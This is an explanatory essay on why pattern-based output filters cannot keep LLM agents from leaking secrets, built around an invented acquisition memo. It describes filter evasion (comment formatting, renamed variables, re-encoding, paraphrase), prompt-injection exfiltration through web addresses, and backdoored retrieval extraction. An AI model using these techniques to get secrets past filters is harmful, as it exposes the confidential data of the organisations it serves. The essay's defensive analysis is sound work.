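# Why pattern-based output filters cannot enforce confidentiality for language-model agents

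## What an agent must keep secret, and how pattern filters try to keep it

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, search and file access. An agent doing office work handles material that not everyone may read, such as customer records, passwords, salary lists and unannounced plans. Organisations had tools for guarding such material before agents existed. Data loss prevention (DLP) products look for sensitive data in emails and documents and stop people from sending it where it should not go. Secret scanners search text and code for credentials such as passwords and access keys. Many organisations now run similar tools on whatever an agent writes.

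Most of these tools are pattern-based filters, which are programs that block or mask output containing listed words, formats or copied passages. They are inexpensive and fast, and an auditor can read their rules. But they test only whether certain text appears in an output. The firm is worried about leaks, meaning any output from which an unauthorised reader learns something about a secret, whether or not the secret appears in it.

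### How an agent works, and how text leaves it

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps of that loop. The application, ordinary software written by the agent's developer, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a search tool and the words to search for. The application runs the tool, since the model cannot run anything itself, and sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result added. This repeats until the model produces something other than a tool request, normally a final answer.

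This accumulated text is the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages and whatever the tools have returned. If a search for a free meeting room returns a confidential memo, the memo normally stays in the context for later steps. The model computes each word from the whole context, so a secret in it can change even the answers to unrelated questions. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) measures this effect.

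Anthropic describes three ways for an agent to continue when a long task fills its context. It can summarise the conversation and start afresh from the summary, write notes to a file and read them back later, or hand parts of the job to other agents, each of which returns a condensed report. All three involve rewording, so an agent may paraphrase a confidential document several times without being asked.

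The reply to the user is only one way text leaves an agent. An agent also sends emails, saves files, runs commands, writes to its own memory and passes messages to other agents. Fetching a web page sends text too, because the site receives the full address the agent requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can get an agent to request an address containing private data and then read the data from the server's logs, even though the chat reply contains nothing sensitive.

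El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) list seven such channels in *AgentLeak* and measure three of them in systems where one agent coordinates others. They ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models of the 2024 generation. Private data that the task did not need appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. Their standard is stricter than confidentiality, because it counts such a message as a leak even if the receiving agent belongs to the same firm and no unauthorised person ever reads it. Still, someone who checked only the final outputs would have had a poor idea of where the data went.

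AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers in *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* to put every output path through the same filter: replies, messages between agents, memory and logs. But AWS's own filter does not examine the arguments of tool calls, according to its *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information). If an agent uses a tool call to save a customer's email address to a file, for example, the address is saved unmasked. A firm that wants those arguments checked has to arrange it separately.

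### What pattern-based filters compare

The simplest filter is a keyword list. AWS's word filters, for example, block words or phrases that exactly match an entry, such as a competitor's name. Exact matching suits project code names and other terms with one usual spelling.

A regular expression describes a format rather than a particular word. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives the Argentine identity number as an example: two digits, a period, three digits, a period, three digits. Many harmless numbers have this format, so Purview, Microsoft's family of data-protection products, also looks for supporting evidence nearby, in this case a phrase such as "DNI" or "Identity" within 250 characters. The more evidence a rule requires, the fewer false alarms it raises and the more real numbers it misses. Microsoft lets administrators trade one error against the other by choosing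 low, medium or high confidence.

Checksum tests reject numbers that have the right format but cannot be genuine. Payment cards and Canadian social insurance numbers use the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid number gives a total divisible by ten. About one in ten random digit strings passes, so the test removes roughly nine in ten false alarms.

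Passwords and access keys often have no checksum and no fixed format. What gives them away is that they look random, and secret scanners can measure this with Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon:

H = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Here p(x) is the fraction of the string's characters that are x, and the sum runs over every character that occurs. The unit is the bit, the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A string of 32 identical letters scores 0, while a string in which 16 different characters each appear twice scores 4 bits per character. The scanner flags strings that score above some threshold, which catches random keys but also harmless strings that look random, such as file identifiers.

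With exact matching, the firm supplies a table of the real values it wants to protect, such as its customers' social security numbers. The table can have up to 100 million rows in the version that Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes. Software turns each value into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input and that nobody can practically reverse, so the filter doesn't hold a readable list of secrets. A format rule picks out candidate strings in the outgoing text, and the filter hashes each one and looks for that hash in the table. Administrators can have the filter ignore differences in punctuation and capitals, but any other change to the string produces a different hash and no match.

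Document fingerprints extend the idea from single values to whole texts. Microsoft's software builds them from blank forms. It reduces the wording of an empty patent application, for example, to a hash, then checks outgoing files for the same wording. An administrator either sets how much of the wording must match, from 30% to 90%, or requires an exact match, in which case even a small deviation prevents detection. The software misses password-protected files and files that contain only images. Other fingerprinting schemes detect copied passages by hashing overlapping runs of words from a finished document and counting how many recur in an output.

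When a filter finds a match, it usually either blocks the output, replacing all of it with a fixed message, or masks the matched text, replacing only that text with a marker such as "NAME". It may also log the event or alert an administrator. Rules for human senders can be less strict. Microsoft lets a firm warn an employee that an email may contain sensitive material, but allow the employee to send it anyway with a business justification. This relies on a person who knows who the recipient is and why they need the document, and an agent working overnight may have no such person supervising it.

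A semantic filter instead judges what an output means, usually with another language model. Trained classifiers, which learn a category from examples, are an older, related approach. Microsoft's *Trainable Classifiers* describes one that sorts an item by what it is rather than by the elements it contains, and suggests using it for merger and acquisition papers, among other things. Commercial products often mix the approaches. AWS's personal-data filter uses machine learning to decide from the surrounding words whether a string of digits is a bank account number, and also applies the customer's own regular expressions. It uses context, which a format rule doesn't, but it still searches for an item that is present in the text.

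### The Norvale memo

In an invented example, an office assistant agent with access to a firm's mail, calendar and files has read a memo saying that the firm will buy a company called Norvale for $340 million on 14 March. Only the board and a few lawyers may know this. The security team puts a filter on everything the assistant writes, which looks for Norvale's name, the price and the date.

A sales manager, who is not one of the people allowed to know, asks the assistant whether the middle of March would be a good time for a team trip. Suppose the assistant writes:

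> Better not. We are buying Norvale for $340 million on 14 March.

The filter matches all three entries and blocks the reply. Now suppose it writes this instead:

> Better not. We are taking over a competitor in the middle of March, for a little over a third of a billion dollars, and your team will be busy.

The reply contains none of the entries, so the filter lets it through. The manager now knows that a takeover is coming, and roughly when and at what price, and can probably guess the target from a short list of competitors.

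The security team can add "takeover", "third of a billion" and "middle of March" to the list. Each entry blocks one wording, but also blocks messages unrelated to the deal. The existing entry for 14 March already stops the assistant from confirming anybody's dental appointment on that day. AWS warns against overly broad masking rules because they degrade the output until users start working around the filter.

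The other pattern tests would also have missed the second reply. A price has no checksum, plain English does not look random, exact matching detects only the exact value, and a fingerprint of the memo detects only the memo's wording. A semantic filter would have had a fair chance of stopping the reply if its operator had described the deal to it, but that would have put the secret into a second model's context.

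### Confidentiality as noninterference

A useful definition of confidentiality has to rule out the second reply as well as the first. Computer security has had one since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference: the requirement that what an unauthorised reader sees would be the same whatever the secret was. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for agents the requirement has to concern probabilities:

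P(output | secret s) = P(output | secret s′)

Noninterference requires that, for every pair of possible secrets s and s′, each output the unauthorised reader could see is as likely under s as under s′. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* represents a program as a table with a row for each secret and a column for each output, where each cell holds the probability of that output given that secret. Under noninterference all the rows are identical, so seeing an output gives the reader no reason to favour one secret over another.

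In the Norvale case, let s be the actual memo and s′ a world where the firm is not buying any company. The assistant must then give each possible answer to the manager's question about the trip with the same probability under both. The paraphrase clearly fails this test. A bare "Better not" also fails if the assistant would have approved the trip had there been no deal. The filter's blocking message fails too if it appears only when there is a deal to hide. Because the definition compares answer probabilities under different secrets, no filter can decide from one output whether it holds.

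Noninterference is often too strict a requirement. Smith's examples are an election, which requires publishing a total that depends on the secret votes, and a password check, which reveals that a rejected guess is not the password. The firm will also have to announce the purchase eventually. Security engineers use the term declassification for a deliberate decision to release information derived from a secret. In systems that attach labels to data (tags that show how sensitive it is or who may read it), declassification changes the label.

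Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, include such exceptions in their definition of leakage for agents, which is the information a response carries about the secret beyond what the policy permits. In their experiments, they replace the secret with an exact marker, a distinctive string, and check whether it appears in the agent's output. They note that finding the marker shows a leak, but not finding it doesn't rule one out, because a paraphrase escapes the test. A pattern-based filter runs the same sort of test in production, so a clean result from it doesn't rule out a leak either.

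### Counting leakage in bits

Where some leakage is unavoidable, it helps to know how much there is. The usual method compares the reader's uncertainty before and after seeing the output:

information leaked = initial uncertainty − remaining uncertainty

A secret with sixteen equally likely values has 4 bits of uncertainty, because four yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates will identify it. An output that narrows the sixteen candidates to four leaks 2 bits and leaves 2 secret. Smith gives the example of a program that takes a random 32-bit number and publishes its last five binary digits, which leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 secret. In standard notation, the leakage is I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O), where H(S) is the entropy of the secret and H(S|O) is the average entropy that remains after the reader sees the output. Leaking zero bits is equivalent to noninterference.

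The same calculation applies to the Norvale paraphrase. Suppose the sales manager had known only that a deal would close sometime in the year. With 365 equally likely days, the uncertainty is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If "the middle of March" means one of ten days, about 3.3 bits remain. The reply therefore leaked about 5.2 of the 8.5 bits, and the filter did not block it even though the date was on its list.

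Bits do not measure how valuable information is. Someone who thought a takeover was as likely as not gains only one bit by learning that there is one, but a share trader would probably pay more for that bit than for all the other bits.

Averages can also mislead. Smith compares two programs that handle a random 64-bit secret number. The first outputs the entire number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise outputs 1, which leaks about 8.2 bits on average. The second always outputs the last nine binary digits, which leaks 9 bits and so looks slightly worse. But the first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second program's output and has one guess has only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of being right. Smith therefore prefers to measure leakage by starting from the probability that an attacker guesses the secret on the first try and converting it into bits.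 This seems the better measure for agents, because an assistant that names Norvale in only one conversation out of 1,000 has a very low average leak even though the firm has lost its secret.

### Three situations

How much a filter catches depends a good deal on whether anyone is trying to extract the secret, and who. Results from one of the situations below are a poor guide to the others.

**Accidental disclosure** happens without anyone trying to obtain the secret. For example, the sales manager asks about a trip, and the assistant mentions the purchase because it is relevant. Misconfigured systems and overly helpful models cause these leaks. Nothing pushes the agent towards unusual wording, so the secret has a fair chance of appearing in the same form as in the memo. Pattern-based filters should therefore work best here, though even routine summarising makes them less effective.

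A curious user is allowed to use the agent but not to read the secret, and tries to learn it by asking questions. The user can ask as often as the system allows, notice which questions trigger a blocking message, and request the answer in another form. All of this happens in the ordinary chat window and takes no technical skill.

An outsider can steer an agent by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the text comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The outsider usually cannot see the agent's replies, so the attack needs both a web page or email that the agent will read and an action, such as a web request, that carries data away. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls these the source and the sink. Most of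 the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send something secret from a conversation to a third party. Most of these fail because the model refuses, but one that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email written to look like routine office correspondence, worked in half of the tests. An outsider who succeeds can also choose the form in which the secret is sent and have a machine ready to decode it.

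A firm's rule about the Norvale memo is the same in all three situations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from 2026, argues that the surrounding system should block a prohibited flow of information whether an attacker, a model error or the model's own misaligned objectives caused it. Measurements of how often agents leak, however, each come from a particular set-up. El Yagoubi and colleagues, for instance, distinguish runs with no adversary from runs in which someone tampers with outside content or controls part of the system. They have no separate category for a user who keeps asking, so their leak rates are a poor guide to what a persistent sales manager could find out.

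## Secret scanners: where matching patterns works

Pattern-based filters work best on access keys, also called tokens, which are strings that one program sends to another in place of a password. The company that issues a key chooses its format, so it can make the key easy for a scanner to find, but nobody designed the contents of the Norvale memo for that purpose.

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, runs one of the largest secret scanners. Its secret scanning feature searches code already in a repository (a project's files and their earlier versions) and alerts the owner to any key it finds. Another feature, push protection, checks new code during upload and, according to GitHub's *Secret leakage risks*, blocks the upload before the key enters the repository. The developer can override the block, but GitHub then raises an alert. Push protection is more like a filter on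 an agent's output than secret scanning is, because it acts before anyone else can read the text.

### What makes an access key easy to recognise

The keys that GitHub issues used to be strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f). The identifiers for saved versions of a project have the same format, so a scanner could not tell the two apart. In 2021 GitHub began starting each key with a short prefix that shows the issuer and the type of key, followed by an underscore. Many kinds of random strings cannot contain an underscore, so accidental matches are unlikely. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce the scanner's false positive rate to 0.5%.

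The last six characters of the new keys are a checksum, a 32-bit number that GitHub calculates from the rest of the key. A scanner can repeat the calculation without contacting GitHub. A random string with the right prefix and length passes this check less than once in four billion tries, compared with one in ten for the Luhn test. The random part of the key grew from 160 to 178 bits, so the new keys are no easier to guess.

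A live validity check tests whether a key still works by sending it to the issuer with a harmless request, such as a query for the account it belongs to. The key is live if the issuer names an account, and fake or out of date if the issuer rejects it. Any other reply is inconclusive. When GitHub scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it got more than 20,000 alerts, but about 18,000 came from five repositories that held only test values and dead keys. Validity checks don't exist for every kind of secret, though. According to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, a firm that gave priority only to secrets it could validate automatically would miss 46% of the critical ones.

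A match can also limit the damage after a leak. *New token formats and secret scanning*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes how the company automatically cancels any of its keys that GitHub's scanner finds in public code. This remedy isn't available when a sales manager learns that a takeover is coming, because that knowledge can't be canceled.

GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for keys from particular issuers. Push protection covers most of them, but only for the most recent key versions that the scanner can identify with confidence, because older formats cause more false alarms. Push protection started in 2022 with 69 patterns that GitHub considered reliable enough to interrupt a developer's work.

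Passwords are harder to detect by pattern because a person can choose almost any string, and no issuer adds a prefix or checksum. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* acknowledges that regular expressions detect them poorly and raise too many false alarms. GitHub's current scanner therefore has a second stage, described in Pogorelec's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026). Regular expressions first pick out candidates, then a small trained language model scores each one using the file's location, variable names and the surrounding text. The model was fast enough for GitHub to try it in push protection too, and that use was in private preview when GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced the model in October.

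Even this second stage starts with a suspicious string. In code, a password usually sits next to a name that identifies it as a password. The Norvale paraphrase contains no suspicious string, and no issuer can confirm whether it is true.

### How accurate the scanners are

Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that flag real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that the scanner finds.

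*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026), the most recent comparison, tests the widely used scanners Gitleaks and TruffleHog against GitHub Autopilot, which Mishra wrote herself and which is not a GitHub product. The test set had 400 artificial keys, 40 for each of ten types, along with 500 lines of real code and 200 harmless strings that looked like keys. Each scanner found either all 40 keys of a type or none, so the experiment gives only ten independent results per scanner. That is too few to establish that any scanner is better than another, and Mishra does not rank them.

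Agents write a lot of ordinary prose, so *IssueGuard* (2026) is closer to their situation. It tested scanners on issue reports, in which developers describe bugs in their own words, and compared them with a new tool that uses a language model to judge the surrounding text. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) is older but still useful because it included GitHub's scanner and used real secrets. It ran nine tools on 818 public repositories containing 4,457 different hand-labelled secrets.

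| Study | Material | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Real repositories | GitHub | 75% | 36% |
| | | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| *IssueGuard* | Issue reports | TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| | | Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| | | IssueGuard | 92% | 93% |
| Mishra | Artificial keys | GitHub Autopilot | 96% | 100% |
| | | Gitleaks | 100% | 80–90% |
| | | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |

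The same scanner can perform very well or poorly depending on the material. TruffleHog scored 60% partly because Mishra put each key in a file by itself, and TruffleHog often looks for a second credential nearby. In a realistic settings file, it detected 83% of the keys of the types it covers. GitHub's 36% is out of date, because GitHub has since added patterns and the AI stage, but it shows that a scanner built to avoid false alarms can miss many secrets. GitHub's scanner found only 14 of the 60 different passwords in the collection. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) cites the same study as evidence that its scanner has the highest precision in the industry.

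Mishra's all-or-nothing result is useful to a firm that knows which keys it uses, because the firm can put a dummy key of each type through the filter and see which ones it misses. It should try each key in several positions, because a rule can depend on the punctuation next to the key, and an agent may put the same key in a sentence, a web address or a command. When Mishra moved the key to a different but ordinary place in a line of code, Gitleaks missed six of the nine types it normally detects.

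### A base-rate calculation

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a day, counting emails, tool calls and notes to other agents, and ten of them contain a real credential. The filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless messages.

- Real leaks blocked: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless messages blocked: 9,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- Share of blocks that are correct: 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

In general, if p is the share of messages with a real secret, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate on harmless messages, then

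precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When leaks are rare, most of the messages the filter blocks are harmless. With one real leak a day instead of ten, fewer than 2% of blocks would be correct, even though the filter's error rates would be the same.

GitHub's forecast of 0.5% for prefixed keys probably meant 0.5% of alerts. That is far better than 0.5% of messages, and in this example it would mean about one false alarm every three weeks. It is hard to get rules for less distinctive secrets near that rate. Even if each rule misfires only once in 20,000 messages, a hundred rules that misfire on different messages will together block 0.5% of harmless traffic.

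A language model can remove many of these errors. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that an extra model-based check eliminated 75.76% of a set of customer-confirmed false alarms. If it did equally well here without losing any real leaks, the agent would have about 12 false blocks a day instead of 50, and 43% of blocks would be correct. Someone would still have to sort out the interrupted tasks. Basak and colleagues cite a warning from the security researchers Chess and McGraw that too many false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool.

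### The case for defence in depth

AWS argues for output filters as part of defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. A model will sometimes write out credentials that are in its context, so AWS advises against relying on the model to censor itself. A separate filter applies the firm's rules whatever the model generates. AWS recommends masking most kinds of sensitive data but blocking any output that contains credentials or private keys. It also recommends checking the text that enters the agent.

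AWS also recommends logging every filtering decision, including the type of data, the action taken and the intended destination. A sudden rise in detections can be a sign of prompt injection, so it should trigger an alarm. This warning seems to me the best argument for using a filter with mediocre recall.

If a secret scanner has an independent one-in-three chance of detecting each leak, and a faulty agent leaks ten times, the chance of at least one alert is 98%.

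Combining scanners also appears to help. In Basak and colleagues' collection, Gitleaks missed 556 secrets, and TruffleHog found at least 438 of them. Together the two tools found at least 97% of the secrets. But adding TruffleHog produced about 91,000 more alerts, 94% of them false.

Both results depend on the safeguards missing different leaks. Two scanners with different rules for access keys will miss different keys, but every pattern-based filter misses a paraphrase. Ten paraphrased leaks could pass through several such filters without producing a log entry, and the firm might take the empty log as evidence that nothing had leaked.

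### Credentials leaked by coding agents

Coding agents routinely handle keys, and there is growing evidence that they leak keys in the code they help write. GitGuardian counted about 29 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. According to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, GitGuardian's report found secrets in 3.2% of commits (saved sets of code changes) co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of commits overall.

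The comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the difference. People who use Claude Code may build more software that connects to outside services and so needs more keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's yearly counts depend on its own detectors and definitions, and that a detected key may not be live. The counts also leave out any secret that GitGuardian's scanner cannot recognise.

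Some leaks come from how agents store information. In *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, Tom Smith (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 repositories. When users tell Claude Code to stop asking permission for a command, the saved approval can include passwords and keys from that command. Developers had published these approvals along with their code. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

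A scanner can catch these leaks because the keys end up unaltered in files. GitHub has been moving its checks closer to the agent. In *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает*, Antipov (2026) reported in November that they now work in the command-line and code-review versions of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. But *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes credentials that existing detectors do not cover, namely those in plain-language instructions and in printed program output that enters an agent's context.

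### When exact matching is reliable

Exact matching works when the secret has one known form, nothing transforms it on the way out, and the filter scans every exit.

A scanner can recognize an access key by its issuer's format. It can catch a long random password by checking messages against a table of the firm's own passwords. If a password in the table is an ordinary word, the scanner would block every message containing that word. GitGuardian attributes half of incidents to secrets without an issuer's format.

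Keys also tend to stay in one form because a changed key doesn't work. An agent can reword a memo and keep its meaning, but it has to copy a database password exactly to log in. Keys can still change by accident, for instance when a program wraps a long key over two lines or converts a file to another format. GitHub's scanner recognises some keys in Base64, a common way of writing data as text, but a scanner has to support each encoding separately, and someone who deliberately re-encodes a key can choose an encoding the scanner doesn't support.

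Scanning every exit is hard. GitHub's own clean-up found secrets in support tickets, bug reports and wiki pages as well as code. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 credentials exposed by running web applications. The best scanner built for stored code found 37% of them, while one built for running applications found 78%. Agents can also leak secrets through short-lived outputs that are never saved to a file, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that repository scanners don't check these outputs.

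The filter also has to run outside the agent's process, because, as *Agent Authenticator* warns, text that takes control of an agent can disable safeguards inside it. A firm that controls the network can force all the agent's traffic through one checkpoint, or keep the key out of the agent's context and have separate software log in for the agent.

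## The code assistant filter that blocked copies but not near-copies

A scanner can rely on an access key keeping its form because a changed key stops working, but prose and program code can change a good deal and still serve their purpose. In 2022, researchers used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, to measure how much this matters for an output filter.

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce long passages of it. Copilot's model had learned from public code, so its suggestions sometimes repeated other people's programs. According to *Preview* (2022), GitHub added an option in June 2022 to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, ignoring whitespace (spaces, tabs and line breaks). The code was public, so the filter protected no secret, but it works much like document fingerprinting in a DLP product.

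### Getting the same code past the filter

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested Copilot's filter with a well-known function from the video game Quake. When they gave Copilot the opening of the function as it appears in public code, the filter blocked the rest. They then laid the opening out as comments, which are notes that a computer skips when it runs a program, and Copilot wrote out the whole function word for word as comments. When they instead gave the variables French names, Copilot kept using French names and wrote nearly the same calculation. A French programmer might well have made this second change without knowing that the filter existed.

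Copilot sometimes produced near-copies without anyone having to change anything. When the researchers gave it passages that occur many times in public text, it occasionally continued them with different capitalization, different whitespace or a small mistake, and the filter let the result through. The whitespace cases surprised the researchers because GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored whitespace. They suspected that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

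GitHub still offers the option and describes it much as it did in 2022: the filter compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with public code and hides "a match, or a near match". The description does not define a near match, so the 2022 tests may not apply to the current filter. Some Copilot products can only point out matches, not block them. In Copilot's cloud agent, which carries out whole programming tasks, matches appear in the session log with a link to the original, according to GitHub. This helps someone checking a licence, but it would not protect a confidential document, because the reader would already have the text.

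### How MemFree works

GitHub had not published its algorithm or Copilot's training data, so Ippolito and colleagues built their own, stricter filter, called MemFree. They used it on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text.

Copilot's filter checks a suggestion after the model has written it. MemFree checks every token as the model writes. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not an access key.) It works as follows:

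1. Before the model runs, software collects every sequence of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the training text.
2. The model proposes its most likely next token.
3. MemFree joins this token to the nine before it and looks for the resulting sequence in the collection.
4. If the sequence is there, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model proposes its next choice.
5. If it is not, the token stays and the model moves on.

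The collection would be slow and bulky as an ordinary list, so MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter. This is a long row of binary digits that all start at 0. Several hash functions convert each sequence into positions in the row, and the software sets the digits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it calculates the positions again. If any digit there is 0, nobody ever stored the sequence. If all are 1, the sequence is probably in the collection, but other sequences may have set the same digits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence, but sometimes reports one that isn't there. Its size in bits is

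m = −N ln f / (ln 2)²

where N is the number of stored sequences and f is the rate of false matches. At the 1% rate that the researchers chose, each sequence takes about 9.6 bits, however long it is. The whole filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the size of the training text.

MemFree blocked exact copies as intended. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 training passages exactly without MemFree and only four with it. Those four appeared fewer than ten times in the training text, so they were not in the collection.

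But the guarantee covers sequences of ten tokens, not whole passages. A 50-token passage can get through if the model changes every tenth token and leaves the other 45 as they were. This happens without any intention to evade the filter. When MemFree rejects a token, the model's next choice is often a close equivalent, and after that the memorised text is again the most likely continuation. In the researchers' examples, GPT-Neo wrote "Wildife" for "Wildlife", changed "claim" to "claims" and replaced words with synonyms, then continued the passage.

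### How many copies an exact test misses

The researchers identified near-copies using BLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that comes from machine translation research. It measures how many runs of one to four words a text shares with a reference. After reading examples, they decided to count anything above 0.75 as memorised.

If you replace every tenth word of a 50-word passage with a word that does not occur in the passage, the new version shares 90% of its single words with the original, 82% of its two-word runs, 73% of its three-word runs and 64% of its four-word runs. BLEU combines these figures by taking their geometric mean, which is 0.76. A text can therefore contain none of the ten-word runs that MemFree forbids and still count as a copy.

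When the researchers applied the 0.75 threshold to GPT-Neo's unfiltered output, they found up to twice as many memorised passages as an exact test had. They warned that some texts above the threshold might not look like copies to a person, and they also saw memorised text below it. Capital letters alone could defeat an exact test. One version of GPT-3 continued 30 of 42 open-source licences closely enough to count as memorised, and it did so for 13 when the opening was entirely in capitals.

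MemFree gave some protection against near-copies. It reduced the average similarity to the original to a BLEU score of about 0.6, regardless of model size, and many of the remaining near-copies were lists of numbers.

These models are very old, but newer work has found the same undercount. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a 50-token output as a near-copy if at most five insertions, deletions or replacements separate it from the original. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it copied 0.61% of the passages exactly and 1.62% exactly or nearly. When it chose partly at random, 1.42% of the passages had at least a one in 1,000 chance of being copied exactly, and 2.57%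 had at least that chance of being copied exactly or nearly.

Larger models can produce more near-copies that an exact filter would miss. In tests of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 76 passages that only the near-copy test detected in the smallest model and 1,606 in the largest. For 1,289 of those in the largest model, the exact passage could not have appeared under the test's settings, so an exact filter would have had nothing to catch. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. The near-copies in *Retracing the Past* (2025) also kept almost all of the original meaning, scoring between 96.4% and 99.7% on a standard measure of semantic similarity.

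Researchers have kept improving exact filters too. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes one that also uses a Bloom filter and is certain to find every quotation of 25 characters or more from a protected collection. This guarantee is valuable for copyright, which mainly protects wording, but a firm with a confidential memo needs to protect the facts, however they are worded.

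### From training data to an agent's context

All of these experiments concern text that a model memorised during training, while an agent's secrets are usually in its context. The firm can use a stricter filter because it has to protect a few documents rather than hundreds of gigabytes of text. But the model can now read the memo instead of relying on an imperfect memory, and it can rewrite all of it rather than change one word in ten.

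Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a stricter filter of this kind. The secret was the developer's instructions, which were in the model's context, and the filter returned an empty reply if the output shared any run of five words with them. Against users who simply asked for the instructions, it worked perfectly on the three models tested. The researchers then had users ask for the text in an altered form that they could change back. With the smallest model in this second test, Alpaca-7B, almost none of these attempts succeeded, because the model could not follow the request. With Vicuna-33B an average of 35% did, and with Llama-2-chat-70B 72%. A more capable model made the same filter weaker. (Those users re-encoded the text rather than paraphrasing it, which is a more general problem.)

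*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) directly measured how often paraphrased leaks succeed. The attackers had tampered with a small model to make it leak documents it had looked up. A filter that blocked outputs with more than 95% overlap cut the success rate for word-for-word copies from 97% to zero, but the rate for paraphrases fell only from 65% to 43%. Because the model was small and 95% is a lenient threshold, the difference between the two drops matters more than the exact figures.

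As Alpay and Alpay warned, paraphrase also hides leaks from researchers who are measuring them. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of privacy in agent systems, annotators found leaks in 100 of 200 outputs. An exact-match test had found 88 of these, but the other 12 revealed part of the meaning without containing any of the listed text. A model can leak a secret this way without being asked to. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), one model avoided its secret word, "violin", but described a slender stringed instrument in a story.

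### Summarising the Norvale memo

Summaries are a more ordinary problem than attacks, because people ask office assistants for them all day. Suppose the memo reads:

> The board has agreed to buy Norvale for $340 million. The deal will close on 14 March. Until then, only the board and our lawyers may know.

A near-copy that would get past a filter for ten-word runs needs two changes:

> The board has agreed to buy Norvale at $340 million. The deal will close on 14 March. Before then, only the board and our lawyers may know.

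And this is a faithful summary of the deal:

> Directors have approved the purchase of Norvale at a price of $340 million, with completion due on 14 March.

The table shows how many runs of words in each text also occur in the memo, ignoring punctuation. The last column is for the second sentence of the assistant's paraphrased reply to the sales manager.

| Length of run | Near-copy | Summary | Reply to the sales manager |
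|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 25 of 27 | 7 of 19 | 5 of 27 |
| 2 words | 22 of 26 | 3 of 18 | 0 of 26 |
| 3 words | 19 of 25 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 25 |
| 5 words | 13 of 23 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 23 |
| 10 words | 0 of 18 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 18 |

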